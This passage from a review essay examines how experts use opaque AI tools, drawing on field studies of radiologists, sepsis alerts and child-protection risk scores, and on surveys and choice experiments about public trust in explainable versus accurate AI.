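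*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a review of the field, still argues for collaboration because physicians and AI may do better together than either could alone, and it favours designs that keep a physician involved. *Beyond autonomy* calls fully autonomous medical AI a fantasy. It points to AMIE, a Google DeepMind system that did better than primary care doctors on 30 of 32 measures of diagnostic conversation. The conversations were typed, with unlimited time, no real patients and no responsibility for what happened next. The result dates from January 2024, so it is a poor guide to what AI can do today, but doing well in a test still doesn't show that a system would do well in a clinic. The Swedish trial doesn't show that AI can work alone in a clinic either, because a radiologist looked at every mammogram.

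Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who go against an AI's advice are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. One advantage of separate roles is that a radiologist who never sees the AI's answer can't be accused of ignoring it, though she also can't catch its mistakes. When the AI handles a case alone, there may be no doctor who has looked at the X-ray if the patient later asks why it was called normal.

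## Field studies of opaque tools at work

Field studies show how people use an opaque tool under a normal workload, but they are a weaker guide to accuracy than experiments. In experiments with clinicians, researchers choose which advice each participant sees and usually know the right answers. At work, a doctor can glance at a tool's output and move on, and often nobody finds out whether that was a mistake.

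### Three departments in one hospital

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital that they call Urbanside. Starting in January 2019, they observed the radiologists for more than 500 hours over ten months. They documented over 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews. The radiologists were also training students and often explained their thinking aloud, so the researchers' notes cover their reasoning as well as their diagnoses.

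Each department had its own AI tool. The chest radiologists' tool marked possible lung nodules (small growths that may be cancer) on CT scans. The breast radiologists' tool marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The children's radiologists' tool estimated "bone age", a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is, from a hand X-ray. All three tools were neural networks that had done well in published tests, and none gave reasons for its results. Radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result.

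In each department, the tool and the radiologist disagreed in most of the cases the researchers observed. Disagreement made the radiologists less certain, because they couldn't tell what the tool had responded to. One breast radiologist could not see why it had marked some specks of calcium but not others that looked identical to her. Yet the chest radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses after seeing the tool's results, while radiologists in the other two departments rarely did.

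### One lung case

A chest CT scan shows the lungs as a stack of thin slices. It may contain hundreds of small white circles that are only normal tissue or bone, and the radiologist has to find any nodules among them. She scrolls through five-millimetre slices for an overview, then through one-millimetre slices. A circle that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, while one that ends abruptly may be a nodule.

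A radiologist called Dr. T had finished searching a scan for nodules when he opened the tool's results. The tool had circled three spots that he hadn't counted as nodules. Puzzled, he went back to the scan and examined each one. Radiologists in his department examined spots by zooming in, scrolling through the neighbouring slices, changing the contrast to judge the density of the tissue, and finding the same place on older scans. Dr. T rejected one of the three marks and added the other two to his diagnosis.

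Lebovitz and colleagues call such checks "AI interrogation practices", meaning the ways experts relate a tool's claims to their own knowledge. The name is slightly misleading, because Dr. T was interrogating the scan rather than the tool. He never learned why the network had circled those spots, but after looking at them closely he could decide without knowing. Even a wrong mark could be reassuring. Dr. F checked two unexpected marks, recognised both as normal bits of protruding bone, and could then be more confident in his own reading.

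The chest radiologists thought these checks were worth the extra time. When the tool failed to load one afternoon, Dr. V messaged a technician, then phoned, and worked on another case while she waited. She eventually wrote her report without it, but reluctantly, because the tool sometimes picked up things she had looked at and ignored.

### Why the other departments used their tools less

Breast radiologists at Urbanside each assessed more than 100 patients on a typical day, spending less than three minutes per patient. They usually gave the tool's marks a quick look and dismissed them. Many of the marks were on things they had already seen and judged harmless, such as scar tissue or a mass that hadn't changed in years. They also wouldn't cancel a biopsy of a spot that worried them just because the tool hadn't marked it.

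The tool gave breast radiologists little help with their hardest question, which was whether an abnormality they could already see was malignant. A chest radiologist worries most about overlooking a nodule, and a circle on the scan helps with that. But if a small oval in the breast has some features of a harmless cyst and some of a tumour, marking it doesn't settle which it is, and zooming in again may not either.

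The bone-age tool didn't show radiologists where on the X-ray to look. They normally compare a child's hand X-ray with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age, but the tool gave results such as "11 years 8 months". In one case, Dr. D estimated a boy's bone age at between 8 and 9, while the tool's estimate was closer to 10. She compared the X-ray with the textbook again, saw nothing new and kept her original estimate.

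Dr. D and a colleague also wondered whether the tool was using the wrist bones, in which case they might have disagreed with it. As premise 3 predicts, they couldn't combine the tool's answer with their own without knowing what it was based on. A heat map might have helped and was technically possible for this tool, but the hospital's version didn't include one.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
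|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's output | Circles on possible nodules | Shapes on suspicious areas | An age in years and months |
| What radiologists could check it against | Many thin slices, adjustable contrast, older scans | A few images of each breast, older mammograms, medical records | One X-ray and a textbook |
| Time for checking | Scarce, but they made time | Under three minutes for the whole case | Scarce, with 40 to 50 other diagnoses a day |
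| How they saw the tool | Finds nodules they might miss | Mostly marks what they have already dismissed | Promising at first, then baffling |

Since all three tools were about equally opaque, opacity alone can't explain why only one department used its tool regularly. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that use depended on whether a tool reduced uncertainty, how much time radiologists had, and how much their other technology let them check its results. They found no important differences in attitudes to AI between the departments, and senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways.

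Three departments are too few to show which of these factors mattered, because the task, the images, the workload and the tool all differed. The tools may also have differed in quality. If the mammogram tool mostly marked harmless tissue, the radiologists were right to ignore it, and explaining its marks might only have helped them dismiss those marks faster. A hospital could test the role of opacity more directly by adding heat maps to the bone-age tool for half of its radiologists.

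The study also didn't measure whether anyone's diagnoses improved. Lebovitz and colleagues' term for what happened in the chest department, "engaged augmentation", describes how the radiologists worked, not how well they did. Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*, go too far in crediting these radiologists' checks with more accurate treatment. One breast case shows why better accuracy is hard to establish. A radiologist had called a patient back because of a spot that the tool hadn't marked, and a colleague who saw the new images judged it benign. Following the tool might have spared the patient a second visit, but without long-term follow-up nobody could say whether the tool had been right.

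Lebovitz and colleagues also argue that a doctor who doesn't engage with a tool's results has in effect handed the decision over to automation. That would be true of doctors who accept results without thinking, which the researchers say sometimes happened. But in nearly all the breast and bone-age cases they describe, doctors ignored the tool, so they were working alone with an extra step. This is closer to the underreliance of the radiologists in the CheXpert experiment.

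### What experts say they need

When asked what they want to know about an AI tool, clinicians don't necessarily ask for reasons. For *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The AI experts tended to offer technical details and performance figures. The clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about whether an output was relevant to their work and what they should do with it. They valued tools that told them something new, and some learned what a system could do by experimenting with it.

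The clinicians largely left it to institutions to make sure that tools were trustworthy and that someone was accountable for them. But they reported having little legal or organisational support when a tool was uncertain or wrong.

Sixteen interviews can't establish what clinicians in general want, and what people ask for may not improve their decisions. Guidance and reasons can also overlap. Dr. D, for example, wanted to know whether the tool had used the wrist bones because the answer would have affected what she did next.

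Some experts have so much trouble using a tool that its opacity never becomes an issue. For *It is there, and you need it*, Simkute, Luger and colleagues (2024) interviewed five software developers and five doctoral researchers at a natural science research centre. The researchers had more data than they could process by hand, and the developers' AI software could have helped, but few people were using it. When the interviewer asked researchers to demonstrate it, all of them struggled with the command line, where users type instructions as text. One called installing the software "absolute hell", and another had a large amount of data that she hadn't been able to analyse at all.

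The developers had assumed that scientists would know the basics. They advertised the software's technical features and expected researchers to work out how it applied to their projects, but the researchers wanted to know this before spending weeks on the software. In her doctoral thesis, *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) argues that training and regular contact with developers should come before explanations, which she says have rarely been effective in practice. Five doctoral researchers at one centre are a narrow basis for this advice, but their difficulties show that low use of a tool is poor evidence that its opacity deters experts.

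### Sepsis alerts and the doctor's own suspicions

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is hard to recognise as it develops, but early treatment saves lives. Many hospitals therefore use software that calculates a risk score for each patient and alerts staff when the score gets too high.

One of the most widely used programs comes from Epic Systems, which sells medical records software. The program's first version, released in 2018, was a logistic regression, which essentially converts a weighted sum of facts about the patient into a score. This kind of model is fairly simple, but Epic's was proprietary, so secrecy hindered outsiders more than complexity did.

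Epic reported that its sepsis model would give a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who didn't 76 to 83 percent of the time. This measure is called the area under the curve, or AUC, and guessing would score 50 percent. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of only 63 percent. The model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients. Of the 6,971 patients it flagged, only 12 percent had sepsis, and only 183 had sepsis that doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

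Part of the gap came from how Epic defined the start of sepsis. Epic counted sepsis as beginning when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed antibiotics could therefore raise the patient's score, and the resulting alert would partly reflect her own suspicion. When researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis were tested or treated, the model did no better than chance (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

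A doctor who treats such an alert as independent confirmation is making an unusually direct form of the error called signal dependence neglect, because her own judgement is one of the model's inputs. She could avoid the error without an explanation of each score if she knew that antibiotic prescriptions affect the score and remembered that she had just prescribed them.

The model's accuracy also depended on the hospital. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. A doctor at such a hospital couldn't rely on the model's record elsewhere, which is another example of the reference class problem.

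Epic's second version, released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees and are harder to follow than a weighted sum. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 82 to 92 percent, compared with 65 to 84 percent for the first version. When they counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, its AUC was still 80 to 90 percent.

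The new model was therefore better despite being harder to read. Its complexity may not be the reason, because Epic also dealt with earlier design problems and let hospitals adjust the model to their own patients. But the first version's main failing was that it gave doctors too little new information, and a readable formula would have made this easier to notice without fixing it.

Even the new version produces mostly false alarms. With the alert set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop it within the next 12 hours. The score that triggered an alert at this setting ranged from 14 out of 100 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a doctor who moved between them would have to relearn what the scores meant. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare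 organisations were still using the first version.

Results for whole hospital visits can also make a model look more useful than it is at the bedside. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises studies that judge a model only once per patient, since the model keeps producing new scores, 93 for the typical patient at Michigan. When Wong and colleagues judged each score separately, the AUC for predicting sepsis at any point in the stay fell to between 72 and 83 percent.

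*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system, in its emergency department. The model learned from 42,000 hospital stays, and every hour it estimates each patient's risk of sepsis within the next four hours. While the model was still in development, clinicians, administrators and data scientists planned how staff would act on its scores, according to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. Staff still didn't get the network's reasons, but they had a procedure for acting on its results, which is close to what the Dutch clinicians wanted.

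It is less clear whether patients benefited. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 review, says that Sepsis Watch improved care. But its figures, such as 62 percent of patients receiving antibiotics within three hours, are from before the hospital introduced the system, so they can't show an improvement. Valan, Prakash and colleagues later tested the model on about 205,000 visits to four emergency departments in another health system (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, 2025). Wong and colleagues cite the model among those with generally better reported accuracy than Epic's second version. This is evidence about the model's predictions, which doctors could still respond to badly.

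### Risk scores in child protection

Social workers who screen reports of child abuse get a lot of context from what the caller tells them. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its screeners a tool that uses government records to score each report from 1 to 20. The score reflects how likely it is that a child in the family will enter foster care or be the subject of another report. For the highest foster-care scores, a screener needs a supervisor's approval *not* to investigate. The tool displays the score without an explanation.

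A technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores for a time. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners had done. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent an investigator to almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Among the families visited in that range, investigators accepted more than half of those whose scores were too low for services, compared with 15 percent of the others.

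Screeners also resisted some scores that were too high. The tool marked some reports for investigation unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. Screeners investigated 66 percent of these reports overall, but only 57 percent of those marked by mistake. They clearly did not follow the tool blindly, although they did little to correct scores that were too high in the middle of the scale.

The screeners may not have realised that any particular score was wrong. They may have reached their own conclusions, since they had done the job without a score before and could hear the allegation and look up the family's records, which showed the correct information even when the tool had misread it. When the correct score called for an investigation, they were about equally likely to start one whatever score they saw. But the tool influenced them overall. After its introduction, the share of these highest-risk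 reports that they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation could have helped or harmed. If the tool had displayed the facts behind each score, screeners might have discovered the fault. Or they might have trusted that summary and stopped opening the original records, which had protected them from the errors.

Later research in Allegheny is less favorable. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), screeners received little information about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable because it behaved unexpectedly, and made a game of trying to figure it out together. The paper also cites a finding that the tool's recommendations were racially biased and that screeners reduced the bias by overruling some of them. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) describes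 a mismatch between what the tool predicts and what screeners have to decide. Screeners relied more on their understanding of a family's circumstances than on a risk calculated from administrative records. An explanation of the score could have made this mismatch clearer, but would not have removed it.

The best evidence that such a score can help comes from a randomised trial in a Colorado county. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 children whose families were reported between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. A score of 15 meant a risk of 14 percent, and a score of 20 meant 48 percent.

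The workers knew what kinds of information went into the score, but not why a particular child's score was high or low. The model was another logistic regression, and its developers had agreed with the county not to reveal which facts it used. The workers did know that it relied mainly on the family's past and did not use the current allegation, and their training included examples of why this mattered. A child with no history of reports might get a low score, but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would still require an investigation.

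Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children whose teams could see the score. A combined index of hospital visits associated with abuse or neglect also fell slightly, by 0.05 standard deviations, but this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046) and needs repeating elsewhere. The total number of investigations hardly changed, so the benefit seems to have come from better choices about which families to investigate. A similar trial in another county was too small to detect effects on children's health.

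The teams' notes suggest that, with the score summarising a family's history, they paid more attention to what it left out, such as who was living in the home and what had changed. They did not simply investigate more children with high scores. They had roughly the knowledge that premise 3 calls for, without an explanation of any individual score, and they seem to have used it well.

Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, which would be synergy. The trial couldn't test this directly because the law didn't allow an algorithm to make these decisions by itself. So the estimate depends on assumptions about what would have happened to children whom the workers and the algorithm would have treated differently.

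The trial measured children's health, not whether their families would have accepted a decision based partly on a score. Risk scores in other public services have been challenged in court. In Colorado, many families whom the teams decided not to investigate never knew that anyone had reported them.

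## Surveys and choice experiments on trust

Conclusion B is that people won't trust the decisions that experts make with opaque tools. It depends on premise 4, that people are willing to rely on a decision about them only if someone can give them the reasons for it. Researchers can rarely watch patients or loan applicants accept or refuse such decisions, so most of the evidence comes from asking people what they think.

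### How much people say they trust AI

Most large surveys find that trust in AI is low. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Jersey Finance's summary of the results, *Global Study*, reports that only 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems.

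Americans are pessimistic about AI too. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports on a survey of 5,119 adults by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. Only 16 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40 percent expected a negative one (Tech Newsday, *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical*, 2026). In another Pew survey, in June 2026, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021.

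These answers are consistent with the claim that opacity reduces trust, but they would look much the same if opacity had no effect. In the first of the two Pew surveys, 67 percent distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59 percent distrusted companies. Someone who thinks a company will use AI to cut staff or collect her data has a reason for distrust that a heat map would not remove. The change since 2021 is also hard to attribute to opacity alone, because deep networks were already opaque then, although more people have encountered them since.

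The result from the global survey that seems closest to opacity is that about half of the respondents felt they didn't understand AI, or when and how it is used (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*). But understanding AI in general is different from knowing the reason for an output. Someone could take a course on neural networks and still have no idea why a bank's network turned down her loan.

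In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked 3,513 people what would make them more comfortable with AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72 percent chose laws and regulation, up from 62 percent in 2023. Later polling by the same institute found 89 percent support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers, according to TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find*. Some supporters may want a regulator to make companies give reasons, while others may want one so that they don't have to look at the reasons themselves.

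Trust in medical AI varies with the wording of the question. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) surveyed 8,000 people in the UK and found that 54 percent supported using AI for patient care, such as diagnosing illness, and 33 percent did not. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) surveyed 2,093 adults about six months later and found 37 percent in favour of AI in clinical decisions and 38 percent against. The difference probably comes from the answer options rather than a change in opinion. The King's survey let people say that they neither supported nor opposed it, and 23 percent did.

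Staff in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) were much keener, and 80 percent of the roughly 2,000 surveyed by the Health Foundation supported AI in patient care. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in an American survey, where patients were more comfortable than doctors as long as humans stayed in charge. The tools are presumably about as opaque in both countries, so something other than opacity must explain the difference.

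### Asking about explanations directly

The Health Foundation also gave people five pairs of statements and asked which of the two mattered more when using AI in health care.

| First statement | Chose it | Second statement | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a lot of evidence that AI tools work | 72% | AI tools are available quickly | 28% |
| Strict rules are in place | 71% | Companies are encouraged to develop AI in the UK | 29% |
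| A human checks the tool's outputs | 70% | People get test results as quickly as possible | 30% |
| AI tools are as accurate as possible | 50% | We can explain why they produced their results | 50% |
| People can get health advice as quickly as possible | 45% | People always get advice from a person | 55% |

The even split in the fourth row is the most relevant result here, and it counts against premise 4 as worded. If people would depend on a decision only when somebody could give reasons for it, far more than half should have chosen the explanation. But the question doesn't specify how much accuracy they would lose by choosing it. A person might give up one correct diagnosis in 100 to have the reasons, but not ten, so her answer would have depended on the loss she imagined.

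People also rate explainability more highly when it is on a list of priorities than when they have to weigh it against accuracy. In December 2025, 2,214 British adults took part in a survey about priorities for regulating medical AI. They put patient safety, accountability and explainability first, ahead of innovation and speed, according to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA.

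By contrast, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, a much larger survey, found that about 70 percent of patients preferred explainable AI and about 73 percent preferred a doctor to lead the decision, even if this made the results slightly less accurate. The word "slightly" may explain much of the difference from the British survey, since it implies that patients would lose little accuracy by getting an explanation. Even so, 62 percent were positive about hospitals that use AI to help with diagnosis. Support ranged from 46 percent among those who said they knew nothing about AI to 80 percent among those who called themselves experts.

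Discussion groups show in more detail what people mean by explanation. The Commission's research included online workshops with 26 people from groups that surveys tend to miss: young people, unpaid carers and people with learning disabilities. They wanted to be told in plain language when AI was being used, what it was doing and whether they could opt out. But they thought having someone accountable for harm was more important than having the technology explained.

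In spring 2026, 78 people took part in another set of workshops in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* reports that participants put accuracy first and saw human oversight as an important safeguard, particularly for risky uses such as diagnosis. They generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician would be with enough time. Thornton, Gardner and colleagues (2026) drew on the workshops and on polling in *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care*, and also concluded that accuracy and human oversight were essential to the public's support.

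"Transparency" in this research often means disclosure. In the King's survey, between 58 and 63 percent of respondents wanted to be told in advance about each of four common uses of AI and to have the chance to opt out. A hospital could do both with a completely opaque network, by posting a notice that a computer program reads every X-ray, naming the doctor responsible and offering a form for those who object. People who say they want transparency therefore do not necessarily want an explanation of why the program gave their X-ray a score of 0.87.

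The public wants a person involved. If an NHS-approved AI disagreed with a doctor's diagnosis, 55 percent of those in the King's survey would want a second doctor to review the case before anyone decided, which Kempt and Nagel also recommend. Only 7 percent would follow the AI because it might be more accurate. The Commission's review of 32 British studies found that human oversight was the condition people set most consistently. Findings on other conditions, including explainability, were sometimes inconsistent. Most of the 32 studies used hypothetical scenarios, and many had small samples.

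### When accuracy and explanation conflict

Better designs make people choose between systems, or vary one feature at a time. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest set of such experiments, seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants valued interpretable AI across a range of uses, whether the system decided alone or only advised, and whether it was more or less accurate. They thought interpretability mattered more when the stakes were high or resources were scarce.

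Nussberger and colleagues then introduced a tradeoff: the more interpretable the AI, the less accurate it was. Participants prioritized accuracy, and did so most in the situations where they had said interpretability mattered most.

These findings are consistent because high stakes make both explanations and accuracy more valuable, and for most participants they seem to have raised the value of accuracy more. Suppose an AI system decides who gets a donated kidney. A patient on the waiting list has much more reason to want to know how it decides than if it were recommending films, but she also has more to lose if it gives the kidney to someone whose body will reject it. Asking people only whether explanations are important will reveal the greater demand for explanations but miss the greater demand for accuracy.

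*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries in the UK. A citizens' jury is a small group, chosen to resemble the population, that hears evidence and debates a question before voting. Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days. The jurors compared three AI systems that differed in accuracy and in how well their decisions could be explained, and voted on which they would want for diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, screening job applicants, and dealing with offenders.

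The jurors preferred accuracy for the two medical uses, but for the other two they valued explanation at least as much as accuracy. They reasoned that an explanation can help a person do better next time and help other people spot a biased system. A rejected job applicant who learns that the program marked her down for a missing qualification can get that qualification. A man with a stroke can do less with the reasons for his brain scan result, and he needs an accurate result within the hour.

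Van der Veer and colleagues suggest that the public may value explanations of medical AI less than professionals often assume. Their 36 participants are far too few to estimate what share of the public would agree with them, but they had five days to think about it, while someone filling in an online survey has perhaps ten seconds per question.

A choice experiment in Denmark had different results. For *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked 1,027 adults to make 12 choices between AI systems that a hospital might use. The descriptions varied in six respects: the type of decision the AI made, how well it explained its decisions, how accurate it was, who had final responsibility, whether it had been tested for discrimination, and how serious the disease was.

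In an experiment of this kind, researchers work out from people's choices how many points each feature adds to a system's appeal. The importance of a feature is then

(its best level − its worst level) / (the sum of these differences over all features).

If having a doctor responsible adds 3 points, a full explanation adds 2 and higher accuracy adds 1, their shares of the total are 50, 33 and 17 percent. In the Danish results, the doctor's final responsibility had a share of 46.8 percent, explanation 27.3 percent and testing for discrimination 14.8 percent. The other three features, including accuracy, together made up 11.1 percent.

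The shares depend on how far apart the levels are, so they don't show that Danes care more about explanations than about getting the right diagnosis. If the least accurate system on offer is as good as a doctor and the best is somewhat better, people can ignore accuracy without much risk. If the worst system had missed half of all cancers, accuracy would no doubt have had a much larger share. Some options also put a doctor in charge, and people may have expected her to catch the system's mistakes with the help of the explanation.

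These studies disagree about whether accuracy or explanation matters more, which is probably unavoidable because people don't trade one for the other at a fixed rate. The rate depends on how much accuracy is at stake, whether a doctor stands behind the decision, and what the person can do with an explanation. None of the studies supports the word "only" in premise 4, because in each of them many people accepted less explanation in return for something else. They support fairly well the weaker premise that, other things being equal, people prefer to have reasons.

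Choosing one system over another isn't the same as trusting it. A patient who prefers an explainable system might still be willing to depend on an opaque one if the hospital had nothing else.

### Explainability and other sources of trust

*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, a meta-analysis of 90 studies by Atf and Lewis (2025), is the broadest evidence on whether people who find an AI more explainable trust it more. Atf and Lewis found a moderate positive correlation and concluded that explainability contributes to trust but is not the main factor.

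Some studies claim more than they can show. *How Can Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Trust and Transparency in Medical Diagnosis* (2026) found a correlation of 0.48 between what people knew about explainable AI and how much they believed in decisions made with AI. The paper treats this as evidence that awareness of AI's reasoning "breeds trust", but the causation could as easily run the other way, since people who like AI read more about it. At that correlation, one measure accounts for about 23 percent of the variation in the other. Participants were recruited through convenience sampling and personal contacts, and the reported p-value of 0.007 would fit a sample of only about 30 people.

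Comparing explainability with other possible sources of trust is more useful. EndoAI (2026) reports that Bracic and colleagues found four things that make people trust and prefer medical visits involving AI: how well the AI performs, whether a clinician is present, whether its developers disclose that they trained it on representative data, and whether institutions govern its use. A hospital can provide all four without being able to explain any of the AI's outputs. This shows that there are other ways to earn trust, but not that explanations are useless.

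Explainability doesn't come first for health professionals either, at least in one small study. *Towards HCXAI*, by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, interviewed six health professionals and surveyed 41. Clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as reasons to trust a system or not, but participants still asked for explanations as a tool for their own work. Most surveys blur this sensible distinction between trusting a system and being able to work with it. A doctor might trust a classifier because of a good trial and still want to know which shadow on a scan it responded to, so that she can combine its answer with what she knows.

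People can also rate one AI system as less explainable than another without rating it significantly less trustworthy. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, 68 clinicians each read one of three vignettes (short invented cases) about clinical AI. The triage system got lower explainability ratings than one called OncoGuide (3.92 against 4.54 on average), but its trustworthiness ratings weren't significantly lower. Trustworthiness got lower ratings than explainability throughout. With so few participants, the comparison could only have detected fairly large differences, so it may have missed a modest effect of explainability on trust.

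The form of the explanation also matters. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, 63 surgeons and physicians decided about blood products for patients before surgery, and then saw a model's recommendation. They accepted it more readily with an explanation in clinical terms than with SHAP figures or no explanation. SHAP figures are computed from the model, but an explanation in clinical terms may be easier to accept because it sounds like a colleague, whether or not it describes what the model did.

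### What doctors and patients want explained

Patients and doctors may want different explanations of the same diagnosis. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) uses clinical scenarios to compare physicians with "patient proxies", people standing in for patients. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, which describe what causes a condition and how. The proxies were significantly more satisfied than the physicians with counterfactual explanations.

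A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the output to change. *Imaginative Thought* gives the example of a bank customer who learns that she would have got the loan if she had asked for $2,000 less. In medicine, a patient might learn that a program would have rated his risk of a heart attack as medium instead of high if his blood pressure had been 20 points lower.

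A patient would understandably like this explanation because it is short, needs no medical training, and seems to tell him what to do. But it may not tell him that. It describes how the program's output depends on blood pressure, and a program can use blood pressure merely because it is correlated with something else. Lowering his blood pressure might then change the score without helping his heart. A physician would be more likely to notice this, which could be one reason for the difference, though the study can't settle that. Also, people who imagine being patients may not want what real patients want.

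These results fit the reasoning of the juries, who valued explanations that help people improve their prospects. A counterfactual is the most direct explanation of that kind. For premises 4 and 5, this means that an expert could have an explanation that satisfies her but none that satisfies the patient. A heat map may help a radiologist find a tumour, but it gives the patient little idea of what could have changed the result.

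### How well people understand human experts

Most people accept decisions from doctors whose thinking they can't follow, perhaps because they wrongly believe they can follow it. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) tested this idea in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, with 2,699 people in five preregistered experiments.

Cadario and colleagues used an old method from psychology, in which people rate how well they understand something like a zip or a flush toilet, write out how it works, and then rate their understanding again. Most people lower their rating, because the attempt shows them how little they knew. In this study, some participants were asked how a doctor diagnoses skin cancer and others how an algorithm does. Ratings fell further for the doctor, because people had overestimated their understanding of her more than their understanding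 of the algorithm.

In the later experiments, people felt they understood human decisions better than algorithmic ones, and this made them more reluctant to use the algorithm. A brief explanation of how the algorithm works made them more willing to use it. The researchers also tested this outside the laboratory with Google advertisements for an app that checks for skin cancer. In a sample of 14,013, advertisements that explained the process were more effective.

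Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) propose a cause in *The human black-box*. People imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another person does much the same, but they do this less with an algorithm. So a man who has looked at his own moles in the mirror thinks he knows roughly what a dermatologist does, but she may recognise a melanoma in a way that neither of them could put into words.

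These experiments support part of the argument about opacity, since finding an algorithm hard to understand made people less willing to use it. But they also suggest that this willingness depends on people feeling that they understand, not on knowing the reasons. With human experts, people seem to be satisfied if they think they could work out the reasons themselves.

The explanations that helped were also about the tool in general. Nobody told participants why the algorithm had classified a particular mole as it did. If a few sentences about how a program compares moles with known cancers are enough to make people comfortable, hospitals can give patients that explanation today, even for a deep network whose individual decisions no one can explain. But a general explanation doesn't help an expert decide whether the program is right about a particular mole.

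The experiments show that the gap in perceived understanding between doctors and machines is partly an illusion. This is relevant to Zerilli and colleagues' complaint that regulators hold machines to a double standard. If people saw how little they understand doctors, they might demand more from doctors or less from machines, but the experiments don't show which reaction would be right.

### What people say and what they do

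Many people use AI even though they are not willing to trust it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and that the share who are worried about AI has also grown. In the 47-country survey, 66 percent said they used AI regularly and on purpose, but only 46 percent were willing to trust it, so at least 20 percent reported using it regularly without being willing to trust it.

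Much of this use involves health, where one would expect opacity to matter more than it does for recipes. In the King's survey, 15 percent of British adults had asked a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP (a family doctor) or another NHS service. They are using some of the most opaque systems ever built, without a doctor to take responsibility for the advice. Among people who had used chatbots for health, 46 percent gave convenience as one of their top three reasons, 45 percent gave curiosity, and 25 percent gave a long wait for the NHS.

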